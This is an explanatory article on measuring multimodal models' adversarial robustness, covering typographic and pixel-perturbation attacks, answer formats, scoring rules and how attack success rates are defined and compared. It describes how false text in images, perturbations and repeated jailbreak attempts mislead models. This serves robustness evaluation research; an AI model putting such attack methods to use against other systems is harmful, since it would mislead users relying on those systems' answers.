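# Measuring the adversarial robustness of multimodal models with multiple-choice and open-ended questions

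## Misleading images, question formats and how answers are scored

In visual question answering, a computer model is given an image and a question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?", and both the question and the model's answer are in ordinary language. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task largely its current form in *VQA*. They collected about 760,000 questions on about 250,000 photographs and clip-art scenes, and had ten people answer each question. The uses they had in mind included helping people with impaired sight. Most systems for the task are now vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. "Multimodal model" is a broader term that includes models that also take in sound or video.

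A model is adversarially robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when someone alters the input to make them wrong. A simple way to measure this is to ask the same question about the original picture (the clean image) and the altered one, then count the answers that change from right to wrong. That count also depends a good deal on whether the tester gives the model a list of possible answers and on the rule used to mark answers right or wrong.

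### Three ways an image can mislead

The simplest way to mislead a model with an image is to write something false in it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a caption match. CLIP correctly classified a Granny Smith apple, but when the researchers taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to the apple, it chose "iPod" with near certainty. This is called a typographic attack, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works. Similar attacks work through sound. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added a synthetic voice naming a wrong answer to a video's soundtrack without changing the frames. Such attacks only work on models that can read the text or recognize the speech. The voice had little effect on PandaGPT,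 an older model in that study, which Chen and Ghadiyaram attributed to poor speech recognition, not robustness.

A pixel perturbation is a small computed change to an image's pixel values that a person would barely notice and that contains no readable text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the usual formal condition as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where δ is the change, ε is a small budget and p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, the budget limits the change to each value. For example, a budget of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 allows every value to change by up to 8 at once, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere between 112 and 128. With p = 0, the budget limits how many values may change.

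The two kinds of attack, pasted text and pixel perturbations, can override each other in the same image. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, summarises experiments in which Stanislav Fort pasted the correct class name onto small test images, so that a deer carried the label "deer". CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Perturbing the pixels of a labelled image still made the answer wrong, a new label corrected it, and a further perturbation made it wrong again, so the most recent change determined the answer. Fort could not explain this simply as damage to the model's ability to read the label.

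Some pictures mislead models without any attacker. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects scenes with stools that look like mushrooms, reflections that look like real objects, and optical illusions. It also cites a vehicle that braked because its perception system mistook the contents of a billboard for objects on the road. The benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, pairs each misleading picture with a similar normal one and asks the same question about both. On the illusions, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat answered 90% of questions correctly with the normal pictures and 61% with the misleading ones. The drop is probably larger than a random sample of such scenes would give, because the researchers removed part of the material that two small models had already handled correctly. Still, attack studies need this paired design, in which the clean picture is the baseline for its misleading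 partner.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the model's answer wrong in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand.

For pixel perturbations, F is the model, X is the input, δ is the perturbation, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given answer. Jain and colleagues define the untargeted problem as finding the δ within the budget that maximizes L(F(X + δ), Y_true), which pushes the output away from the true answer. The targeted version minimizes L(F(X + δ), Y_target), which pulls the output towards the chosen answer.

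Typographic attacks usually need no such optimisation, but they still have a natural target, the thing named by the word in the picture. Chen and Ghadiyaram choose this word at random from the wrong answers and count the attack as a success when the model's reply matches it.

Since the target answer is chosen to be wrong, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but the reverse need not hold. If the attacker wrote "fire hydrant" and the model says "house", the text may have caused the error, but the model did not give the attacker's answer. How much the two counts can differ depends on how many wrong answers the model can give. A yes/no question has only one, so, refusals aside, any error is also a targeted success.

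### From yes/no to free text

Multiple-choice and open-ended questions are the ends of a range, and many tests fall between them. The datasets in Chen and Ghadiyaram's study cover four points on this range: one has videos to classify as harmful or harmless, another lists a few answer options, a third has 49 possible object labels, and the fourth requires a short answer such as the name of an instrument. Agrawal and colleagues posed their questions both with 18 candidate answers and with none, and mention earlier work that took all answers from a closed set of 16 colours or 894 object categories.

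Open-ended tests differ in the length of answer they allow. Agrawal and colleagues asked their annotators for a brief phrase instead of a sentence, and 89.32% of the answers were a single word. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), the model receives only the image and the question in the open-ended condition and can reply with up to 256 tokens (word fragments), enough for a paragraph. Scores from both kinds of test could be labelled "open-ended", but one-word and paragraph-length answers would call for rather different scoring.

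A model that guesses at random is right half the time with two answer options, a quarter of the time with four, and about 2% of the time with 49. It also picks the attacker's target answer at those rates, so guessing can account for part of an attack success rate.

The content of the answer options matters as well as their number. Agrawal and colleagues asked three people to answer each question without seeing the picture and used their guesses as plausible wrong options, then added the ten most common answers in the dataset and some random ones. In MVI-Bench, at least one wrong option is the answer a person misled by the scene would give. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tests whether models can identify fonts and other properties of text, and its harder questions include wrong options that look similar to the right one. Plausible wrong options like these make a question harder even when the image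 is unaltered.

A list of options also shows the model which answers are possible, and the order of the options can affect its choice, so both MVI-Bench and *Reading ≠ Seeing* shuffle them. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* points out that removing the list removes these effects. If the false word in a typographic attack is also a listed option, it appears in both the image and the question. But the right answer appears in the question too, and testing is needed to tell whether the repeated false word or the listed right answer influences the model more.

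### Four ways to score a reply

**Option-letter match** compares the letter the model picked with the correct letter. The hard part is finding the model's letter, because models often write a sentence instead of just "A". *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) first looks for explicit patterns such as "answer: (c)". If it finds none, it compares the reply with the wording of the options. If the correct option is A, "traffic sign", the replies "(A)" and "Traffic sign" both score 1. A simpler program that accepted any stand-alone letter would mistake the "a" in "It is a fire hydrant" for option A.

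**String match** compares the reply with a reference answer, character by character. Testers usually standardise both first. Agrawal and colleagues convert text to lower case, write numbers as digits, and remove punctuation and articles, so "The Dog." matches "dog". But "on the right" still fails to match "right". A looser variant accepts any reply that contains the reference, so it can accept wrong answers. If the reference is "dog", it would accept "I first took it for a dog, but it is a fox". *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in vision-language models, warns that this looser rule favours wordy models and gives credit for passing mentions.

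**VQA accuracy** uses string matching but gives partial credit by comparing the model's answer with those of ten human annotators. If n annotators gave the same answer as the model, the score is min(n/3, 1). *Read or Ignore?* includes a photograph of a watch for which six annotators wrote 5:41, two wrote 8:00, one wrote 5:40 and one wrote 5:42. The reply "5:41" scores 1, "8:00" scores 2/3, "5:40" scores 1/3, and "9:15" scores 0. (The official protocol leaves out each annotator in turn and averages the ten results, which lowers the score for "8:00" to 0.6.) Partial credit is reasonable for questions on which people disagree, but it makes successful attacks harder to count. If false text moves a model from "5:41" to "8:00", the model loses a third of a point, and evaluators have to decide whether that counts as a successful attack.

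VQA accuracy still depends on exact wording. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, examined 400 replies that scored below 0.5 even though at least four out of five people had accepted them. In about 34% of these, the question had several good answers; in 28%, the reply gave more or less detail than the references; and in 21%, it used a synonym. In 8%, the people had wrongly accepted the reply. The researchers picked only cases where the metric and the people disagreed, so the percentages show how common each cause of disagreement was, not how often the metric fails.

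Scoring answers by computed similarity of meaning can fail because common similarity measures place "left" close to "right", and on many questions the difference between those words determines whether an answer is correct. Both Agrawal and colleagues and Mañas and colleagues make this objection.

**A judge model** is a language model that reads the question, the reference answers and the reply, and decides whether the reply is right. Mañas and colleagues have theirs write a short justification and then a rating of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 respectively. A competent judge should give a 3 to the reply "on the right" when the reference answer is "right". Their judge normally does not receive the picture, so it can only compare text (including a description of the picture brought no significant benefit). Among newer tests, *MemLens* uses one judge that gives a correct/incorrect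 verdict. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) first accepts any exact match, then sends the remaining replies to three judge models and takes the majority verdict. Judges also make mistakes, which matter most for attacks on free text.

The scoring method is chosen separately from the question format. Agrawal and colleagues applied VQA accuracy to their 18-option questions too, so choosing an option that only one annotator had given could still earn a third of a point. All four methods, as described, measure only correctness. To find out whether an attack redirected the model, the tester also has to compare the model's answer with the attacker's word.

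### One traffic sign, asked twice

Waseda and colleagues illustrate how they built their benchmark, RIO-Bench, with a street scene containing a traffic sign, sky and a tree. They add the words "fire hydrant" to the picture, which contains no hydrant. They chose these words because traffic signs and fire hydrants are both found on streets and so are close together in the hierarchy of object classes, and a label from a close class is more misleading than one from a distant class.

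The multiple-choice question is "Which object is present in the image?", with the options (A) traffic sign, (B) fire hydrant, (C) house and (D) boy. The open-ended question is "What objects can be seen in the image? Answer only with object names." Its accepted answers are traffic sign, sky and tree. The table sorts some possible replies to the attacked picture.

| Reply | With four options | Asked freely |
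|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | Correct | Correct |
| Tree | Not on the list | Correct |
| House | Wrong, not redirected | Wrong, not redirected |
| Fire hydrant | Wrong, redirected | Wrong, redirected |
| Traffic sign, fire hydrant | Not on the list | Ambiguous |

Suppose a model answers an open-ended question with "traffic sign" on the clean image and "tree" on the attacked one. The text in the attacked image may well have caused the change, but no scorer would detect it because both answers are correct. With four options, the model can't switch to a correct answer that isn't listed.

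The reply in the last row, "traffic sign, fire hydrant", is harder to score. It is wrong under exact string matching but right under the looser rule, because it contains "traffic sign". If the tester also searches for the attacker's word, the same reply counts as both a correct answer and a successful attack. Waseda and colleagues use an open-ended score that adds 1 if the reply matches an accepted object by similarity of meaning (a method called CLIP-Match) and subtracts 1 if it matches the attack word. A reply that names both therefore scores 0. This is a defensible compromise, but a reply that matches neither also scores 0, so the score alone cannot separate a model that recognized the sign and repeated the attack word from one that missed everything.

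Naming both is a mistake if the answer lists a hydrant as an object in the street, but not if it reports the words in the picture. The instruction to answer only with object names left the model no way to indicate that it was reporting words. Shah raised the same concern about the apple. CLIP had to complete a caption with a single class name, so "iPod" may have scored highest even though the model registered an apple with a piece of paper on it. He later shared demonstrations that better-worded prompts made these attacks on CLIP much less effective. The same doubt applies to option B on the traffic-sign question, which shows that the model chose the false label over the sign when it could name only one of them.

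## How errors on clean images enter an attack success rate

A model that answers 40% of questions wrongly on clean images will also get many wrong on attacked images, even if the attack does nothing. An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases that a tester counts as successes. Researchers define it in several ways, and the definition determines whether those errors count towards it. For untargeted attacks, four numbers are enough to describe how the definitions differ.

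### Four outcomes for each question

The tester asks each question once with the clean image and once with the attacked one, so each question belongs in one of four cells. The letter in each cell is the number of questions in it, and N is the total.

| | Correct on attacked image | Wrong on attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean image | a | b |
| Wrong on clean image | c | d |

Clean accuracy is (a + b)/N and attacked accuracy is (a + c)/N. Four metrics follow:

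- Raw ASR = (b + d)/N. This counts every error on the attacked images, so it equals one minus the attacked accuracy.
- Accuracy drop = (b − c)/N, the clean accuracy minus the attacked accuracy.
- Relative drop = (b − c)/(a + b), the accuracy drop as a share of the clean accuracy.
- Conditional ASR = b/(a + b), the share of correct clean answers that turn wrong.

At least two of these measures are called ASR in published work. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) perturbed the soundtracks of videos and counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the attack, which makes their measure conditional ASR. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses "ASR" for the accuracy drop under untargeted attacks on its object-locating task.

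Conditional ASR minus the relative drop is c/(a + b), the number of answers the attack happens to correct divided by the number that were right before the attack. Conditional ASR is therefore always at least as large as the relative drop.

Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right with options and 60% without, and an attack flips 30% of the correct answers in each format and corrects none. Per 100 questions:

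| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean images | 90 | 60 |
| Flipped from right to wrong | 27 | 18 |
| Correct on attacked images | 63 | 42 |
| Raw ASR | 37% | 58% |
| Accuracy drop | 27 points | 18 points |
| Relative drop | 30% | 30% |
| Conditional ASR | 30% | 30% |

The model looks much more vulnerable on open-ended questions when measured by raw ASR, more vulnerable on multiple-choice questions when measured by accuracy drop, and equally vulnerable on both when measured by relative drop. Raw ASR is the easiest of the three to dismiss as a measure of the attack, because 40 of the 58 open-ended errors were already present on clean images. Raw ASR therefore overstates the vulnerability of a weak model, while accuracy drop understates it, because the drop cannot exceed the model's clean accuracy.

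Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) encountered this problem with text questions in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of each question and measured how much this changed the model's chance of answering correctly. GPT-4.1's chance barely changed on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set, but the model got only 3.8% of those questions right without the added words. They warn against reading such a result as robustness.

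Their study also shows that cell c can be large. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became 8.5 points more accurate with the nonsense text in front, while accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by 13.6 points on average. On a set of factual questions, Mistral Large 3 lost only 1.8 points overall, but the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost 51.6 points on average. The nonsense text wasn't designed to mislead and no images were involved, so these figures don't measure how often an image attack corrects answers, but they do show that many answers can break even when overall accuracy drops only slightly.

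*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but smaller effect with images. It tested "decision models", which return a choice or a score instead of text. One of the 17 vision models, GEV-26B, was slightly more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. Its accuracy drop was therefore negative, which is impossible for a conditional ASR.

If the attack in the worked example also corrected 6 of the 40 open-ended questions that the model had missed, the relative drop would fall from 30% to 20% and the conditional ASR would stay at 30%. Both figures are valid. The conditional ASR is more useful to someone who relies on each individual answer, because it counts all 18 answers that the attack turned from right to wrong, while the relative drop is enough for someone who only needs a good average, because it reflects the net loss of 12. Readers can calculate either figure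 if a paper reports all four cells.

### When the model already gives the attacker's answer

The baseline for a targeted attack is the clean target rate, which is how often the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on the clean image. If a question has k options and the model's errors are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones, the expected rate is the clean error rate divided by (k − 1). With four options, a model that errs on 10% of clean images gives the target answer on 3.3% of them, and one that errs on 40% gives it on 13.3%.

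The formula holds even for unevenly spread errors if the tester picks the target at random from the wrong options, as Chen and Ghadiyaram do, because a random pick matches the model's wrong answer once in k − 1 times on average. It no longer holds when the tester picks the target for its plausibility. With no text in the picture, a model unsure about a traffic sign could well say "fire hydrant" more often than "boy". On their rating tasks, Lan and colleagues set the target at the end of the scale farthest from the right answer, which a model is less likely to choose by mistake. Their text attacks on those tasks often made the score wrong without moving it to the target. An open-ended question has no k, so the tester has to measure the clean target rate by running the model on the clean images.

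To remove the baseline, call the clean target rate t₀ and the attacked target rate t₁, and suppose the attack redirects a fraction r of the replies that were not already on target. Then t₁ = t₀ + r(1 − t₀), which rearranges to

r = (t₁ − t₀)/(1 − t₀), or (attacked − clean)/(1 − clean).

Suppose the model gives the attacker's answer on 30% of attacked images. The corrected rate is 27.6% if the clean target rate is 3.3%, but 19.2% if the clean target rate is 13.3%, which is about a third below the original 30%.

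The derivation assumes that replies already on target stay there, so it understates the strength of an attack that moves some of them off target. It also assumes that the clean image is the right comparison, which is more doubtful. If an attack only blots out the picture, a model with four options would guess, and would hit any given target 25% of the time. With a clean target rate of 3.3%, the formula would count 22% of replies as redirected, even though the attack pointed to no answer. Separating the effect of the false word from that of the damage to the picture requires a control image with similar damage and no target.

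A tester who has kept the paired clean and attacked replies can count the redirected cases directly, without the first assumption. *InfraPatch* (2026), which places grey patches on infrared images, does this. For free-text replies, it includes a case only if the clean reply does not mention the target, and it counts the attack as successful if the attacked reply contains the target word or a listed synonym. For yes/no questions, the clean reply must be "no" and the attacked reply an unambiguous "yes". A reply that contains both words does not count.

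*InfraPatch* defines that metric inconsistently in two ways. Its text includes clean replies that already contain the target in the denominator, but its formula excludes them. If 10 of 100 clean replies already contain the target and the attack redirects 30 of the others, the success rate is 30% by the text and 33% by the formula. *InfraPatch* also presents the result as one metric across tasks, although the cases that qualify differ. In classification the clean answer must be correct, whereas a free-text reply only has to omit the target, even if it describes the image wrongly.

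### The floor that guessing leaves

A blotted-out picture also shows the limit of what an untargeted attack can do to a multiple-choice score. With four options and no information from the picture, a model that guesses evenly still gets 25% right. If its accuracy was 90% before the attack, the raw ASR is 75%, the conditional ASR is 75% and the relative drop is 72%. (The three-point gap comes from cell c. Out of 100 questions, the model now gets 2.5 of the 10 it used to miss right by luck.) Asked for free text, the same model would rarely give the right answer, and the conditional ASR would be close to 100%, even though the picture has lost all its information in both formats.

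This 25% floor holds only for attacks that remove information. A false label that steers the model to a wrong option can push accuracy below it, even to zero.

The usual remedy supposes that the model knows a fraction p of the answers and guesses the rest evenly. Accuracy is then p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives

p = (accuracy − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

Correcting for guessing uses the same algebra as correcting for the clean target rate, with the accuracy expected from random guessing as the baseline. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how multimodal models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately because the number of options, k, varies. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1/(k − 1). *STEER-ME* (2025) uses the same penalty for questions on microeconomics. Exam boards used this rule long before these papers and call it negative marking. *Check The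 Scoreboard* (2026) borrows it from them and lets the model abstain for zero points, which is also what a blind guess earns on average.

*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of industrial questions, has one format in which the model marks each of several statements true or false, and another with four options and one right answer. Blind guessing would score 0.5 on the first format, while a score of 0.5 on the second is well above chance.

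In the worked example, the correction changes the multiple-choice accuracies from 90% and 63% to 86.7% and 50.7%. This raises the relative drop from 30% to 42%. The drop for the open-ended questions stays at 30%, assuming none of those answers were correct by luck.

I would not put much weight on that reversal in general, because the correction assumes that a model either can identify the answer or has no information about it.

 

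A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others will score 50% on average. The formula then estimates that it knows 33% of the answers, when it actually has only partial knowledge of each. *Check The Scoreboard* similarly argues that plain accuracy cannot distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge. In one of its alternatives, the model lists the options it believes are wrong, so it can get credit for partial knowledge. This method changed the ranking of 31 language models more than rewording the instructions did.

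The floor may not be 1/k either, because the wording of a question and its options can give the answer away. For that reason, *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) includes a random-choice control and a control in which a language model gets the question and options without the audio. The text-only control is the better floor for an attack that destroys the information in the non-text input.

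The correction works worst for typographic attacks, whose misleading text can push accuracy below chance, and better for blur and noise. If a false label lowers four-option accuracy to 10%, the formula returns −20%, which can't be a fraction of answers known. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar correction to agreement between a model's answers and its later judgements, and interprets negative values as systematic disagreement. For an attacked model, a negative value would similarly mean that something pulled it towards wrong answers.

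### Answers that change on a rerun

A model can change its answer even when nobody has altered the image, so the attack may not have caused every flip from right to wrong that has been attributed to it so far. Language models produce text by drawing each token from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always take the most likely token, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) adds that this holds "at least theoretically". *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) ran the same college mathematics questions 20 times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and the accuracy still varied.

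How much a vision-language model's answers vary between repeated runs depends heavily on the model and the task. *M³-Test* (2026) reran two Qwen models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. It rechecked 325 correct clean-image answers to questions with attack-related failures, and all were correct again, even though the rerun used different batch sizes. In contrast, *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) repeatedly sent Gemini 3.1 Pro identical requests about 43 home videos, and between 16.3% and 37.2% of the clips received different verdicts across runs, depending on the configuration. Reasoning models sample a chain of intermediate text before they answer, so setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same verdict. These figures are probably near the high end, because they also come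 from yes/no judgements on borderline cases with few clips.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) falls between the two. Six models each traced paths through 300 images three times. Agreement between runs on which images a model got right ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Most of the errors were stable, but at 0.64, running each image only once would lead to a fair number of flips being wrongly attributed to the attack.

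Rerun noise raises conditional ASR but, on average, not the accuracy drop. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. On the clean images it gets about 90 right. If the "attack" is just a second run on the same unchanged images, about 5 of those 90 answers turn wrong, and about 5 of the 10 wrong answers turn right. The accuracy drop is zero, as it should be, but the conditional ASR is 5/90, or 5.6%.

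The problem grows as the model becomes less certain. If it always answers 40 questions correctly, answers another 40 correctly half the time, and always gets the remaining 20 wrong, its clean accuracy is 60% and the same empty attack has a conditional ASR of 10/60, or 16.7%. Conditional ASR excludes questions the model got wrong on the clean image, but it still includes those the model got right by chance and may get wrong on the next run. If the model is less certain on the open-ended version of a test, that version will therefore look more vulnerable even without an attack.

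Evaluators can address this directly by rerunning the clean image and reporting how often a correct answer becomes wrong. Lan and colleagues did this for their text tasks by repeating each unchanged request eight times and counting a failure if any repeat was wrong. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 10% across 16 groups of tasks. In the group with the highest rate, security incidents, which had only 30 cases, the combined attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time, more often than the reruns failed. After the researchers excluded successes in which the edit might have changed the right answer, the attack success rate fell to 10.0%, no higher than the failure rate from reruns.

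Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it. They collected 20 replies to each unaltered question, then drew mock "before" and "after" groups from that one pool, so any difference between the groups had to come from chance. The average difference is the noise floor. They describe subtracting it as a correction and do not claim that the result is an unbiased measure of the effect.

Testers can also be stricter about which questions enter the count. If a question must be answered correctly three times on the clean image, only about 2.5 of the 20 coin-toss questions get in, and the empty attack scores 1.5% instead of 5.6%. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) calculates that, with five options, ten independent guesses are all correct about once in ten million tries. But a model's guesses may not be independent. A model that always picks C when it doesn't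 know the answer will pass every repeat of a question whose answer is C, unless the tester shuffles the options between runs.

### Which questions enter the comparison

Conditional ASR is also hard to compare between formats, because it covers different questions in each. In the worked example, it is computed over 90 questions with options and 60 without. At least 30 questions therefore count only in the multiple-choice version. The model could not answer these without options, so an attack may well change its answers to them more easily. Both formats could then have a rate of 30% even if the rates differ on the questions the model can answer in both formats.

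The fix is to keep only questions that the model answers correctly in both formats. Lan and colleagues did this with edited text that they built against one answer format and then reused in another. For edits built against multiple-choice lists, the ASR fell from 28.7% to 20.3% when the model instead judged statements true or false (916 inputs). For edits built against true-or-false statements, it fell from 18.3% to 13.4% when the model chose from a list (883 inputs). Each comparison uses the same questions, so the drop reflects the change of format. Part of that change is that the edits were tuned to the first format and not the second. Lan and colleagues caution against ranking the formats by the 28.7% and 18.3%, which come from different inputs. Keeping only shared questions also discards those that are hard in either format, which leaves an easier test.

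Selection can also help exclude errors caused by hidden or damaged evidence. Text or a logo pasted over an object may hide it, so the model may answer wrongly without being misled by the text or logo. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) masks the area under the pasted material and keeps an image only if the model still classifies it correctly. Lan and colleagues ask two outside models to answer from the altered image and count a success only if both answer correctly. For ordinary image damage such as blur and noise, this check reduced one model's ASR from 70.4% to 47.0% and another's from 47.2% to 26.4%. They kept the denominator fixed, so the entire drop comes from successes that failed the check. Some of those may still be real successes on images that the outside models also found hard.

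After choosing the questions, the tester should use a statistical test that pairs each question's clean and attacked answers. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) does this for reworded questions, pairing whether each answer was right before and after the change. The standard tool for such data is McNemar's test, which ignores cells a and d and checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would allow. Its basic statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and values above about 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. On 200 questions, a 6-point drop is significant if 18 answers went from right to wrong and 6 went from wrong to right, which gives a statistic of 6.0. If those counts were 60 and 48, the statistic would be 1.3 and the same drop could easily be chance.

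In the second case more than half the answers changed, but the test does not detect this because it measures only the net effect. To find out whether an attack makes answers less stable, the tester has to compare the flips under attack with the flips when the same questions are rerun on clean images.

### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) puts these problems into a general framework. Its running example is jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse), but the argument applies to success rates of any kind. The paper treats a reported ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the survival rate among future patients. Two ASRs then support a claim about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if it makes sense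 to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence) and each ASR soundly measures its own probability (measurement validity).

Researchers found that comparisons of attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading when they allow different numbers of attempts. In one published comparison, one method scored 89% and the other 31%. For the first, the testers drew 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and graded that. For the second, they graded a single reply. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that is 98%.

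Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on an older chatbot, Llama 2 13B Chat. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. This can happen because the single-attempt rate is an average over requests. An average of 20% could mean that one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case 49 attempts still give 20%, or that every request succeeds a fifth of the time, in which case 49 attempts give nearly 100%. Higher temperatures gave more requests a nonzero chance of success, so more of them succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

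As a baseline, the researchers also sent each unmodified request 50 times to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best specialised method had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and many others had stayed below 60%. The researchers acknowledge that the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, because the two studies used different judges. Even so, the result shows that a method with many attempts needs a baseline with equally many.

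For images, the equivalent baseline comes from asking the model about the clean image as many times as the attacker gets to try. A model that errs on a clean image 10% of the time, independently on each run, will err at least once in ten runs 65% of the time. Lan and colleagues report some success rates per attacked version and others per question, where a question counts as a success if any of its versions succeeds. For one model, brightness changes succeeded on 10.5% of questions and blur on 60.3%, with five strengths tried for each. The rate across all five kinds of damage, which allows 25 tries per question, was 70.4%. That rate is a fair measure if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but a poor estimate of how often a single altered image would succeed.

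A measurement can be invalid even when the definitions match. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests on which chatbots had "failed" 31% to 52% of the time with no attack. Many of the requests were harmless. Of the ten on political activities, the researchers judged that complying would clearly break the stated policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Wrong or incomplete reference answers cause the same problem in visual question answering, because a sensible reply then counts as an error before the attack begins. The judge can also distort the comparison. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems scores their success rates at 46% and 60%, although the true rate is 50% for both.

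One altered picture that reliably fools a model proves a weakness without any success rate, so the framework does not cover every use of an attack. It also allows procedures to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test of toxic language in Canada needs different methods for English and French but can still measure the same thing in both. Similarly, a tester may match option letters for multiple-choice questions and use a judge model for open-ended ones, as long as both methods count the same kind of failure, on the same questions, with the same number of attempts.

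## What the question format does to accuracy without an attack

In the worked example above, a model scored 90% with answer options and 60% without, a gap of 30 percentage points. Measured gaps vary widely. For one model on one dataset, the gap was either 57 points or less than one point, depending on how the testers marked the open-ended answers.

### One model with and without options

In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 vision-language models open-ended questions from VQAv2, the successor to the dataset of Agrawal and colleagues. They asked for short words or phrases and scored the replies with the dataset's official string-matching program. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32%. After the researchers checked the replies that had not earned full marks by hand and corrected the program's mistakes,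 GPT-4o's score rose to 88%. The program had rejected "On his chin" where the reference answer was "chin", "Two sinks" where it was "2", and "Streetlights" where it was "street lights".

AutoConverter, a system of several GPT-4o agents, turned questions from VQAv2 and 19 other datasets into four-option questions. Some agents write wrong options that imitate common mistakes, such as misreading the picture, and others pick the hardest of these and check that only one answer is right. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on the VQAv2 questions in this form.

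With string matching, removing the options seems to raise the clean error rate from 11% to 68%, but with human marking the rate rises only to 12%. A study that calculated the raw attack success rate from string-matched replies like these would get 68% on unaltered images.

The near-tie between 88% and 88.7% is weaker evidence than the jump from 32% to 88%. The four-option score comes from a sample of at most 500 VQAv2 questions, and the paper does not state whether the free answers were to the same questions. AutoConverter is also designed to produce hard options, so the score might have been higher with ordinary ones. The researchers rechecked only replies that had lost marks, so their corrections could only raise the free-answer score.

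A tester can't correct the string-matching baseline by adding a constant, because the error differs between models. The string-matching ranking of the 12 models had a correlation of only 0.09 with the ranking by a GPT-4o judge that agreed closely with people. The ranking from multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the judge's.

Baseline scores can also depend on which version of a judge model marks the replies. Zhang, Su and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4o mark identical replies to another set of questions, with answers averaging 63 words. Both versions ranked the models in the same order, but one gave scores 6% higher, mainly because it gave nearly correct replies 1.0 where the other gave 0.9. If a tester marked the clean replies with one version and the attacked replies with the other, the difference in marking would look like an effect of the attack.

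### True answers at the wrong level of detail

Some free answers lose marks because the question is ambiguous. In *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024) turned collections of labelled images into questions such as "What's this?" If the label is "porcupine" and the animal is sitting in a tree, a model may reasonably describe the tree, so the researchers cropped each picture to the labelled object. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, cropping raised the accuracy of free answers from two versions of the model BLIP-2 by 8 and 9 points. Cropping added less than 6 points when BLIP-2 instead matched each picture against the full list of class names, because the list had already removed some of the ambiguity.

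The wording of the question also affects accuracy. The researchers asked about everyday objects in three ways, including "What is in the image?" and "What's this?", and the accuracy of one model, InstructBLIP, had a standard deviation of about 8 points across the three wordings.

They marked the replies with CLIP-Match, a method from earlier work by Conti and colleagues that Waseda and colleagues later adapted for their attacked images. A text encoder converts the reply and every class name into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The program then assigns the reply to the class with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For a picture labelled "cougar", the reply "a mountain lion" had a similarity of 0.79 to "cougar" and 0.68 to "lion", so it counted as correct. A looser version accepts the reply if the right class is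 among the five most similar.

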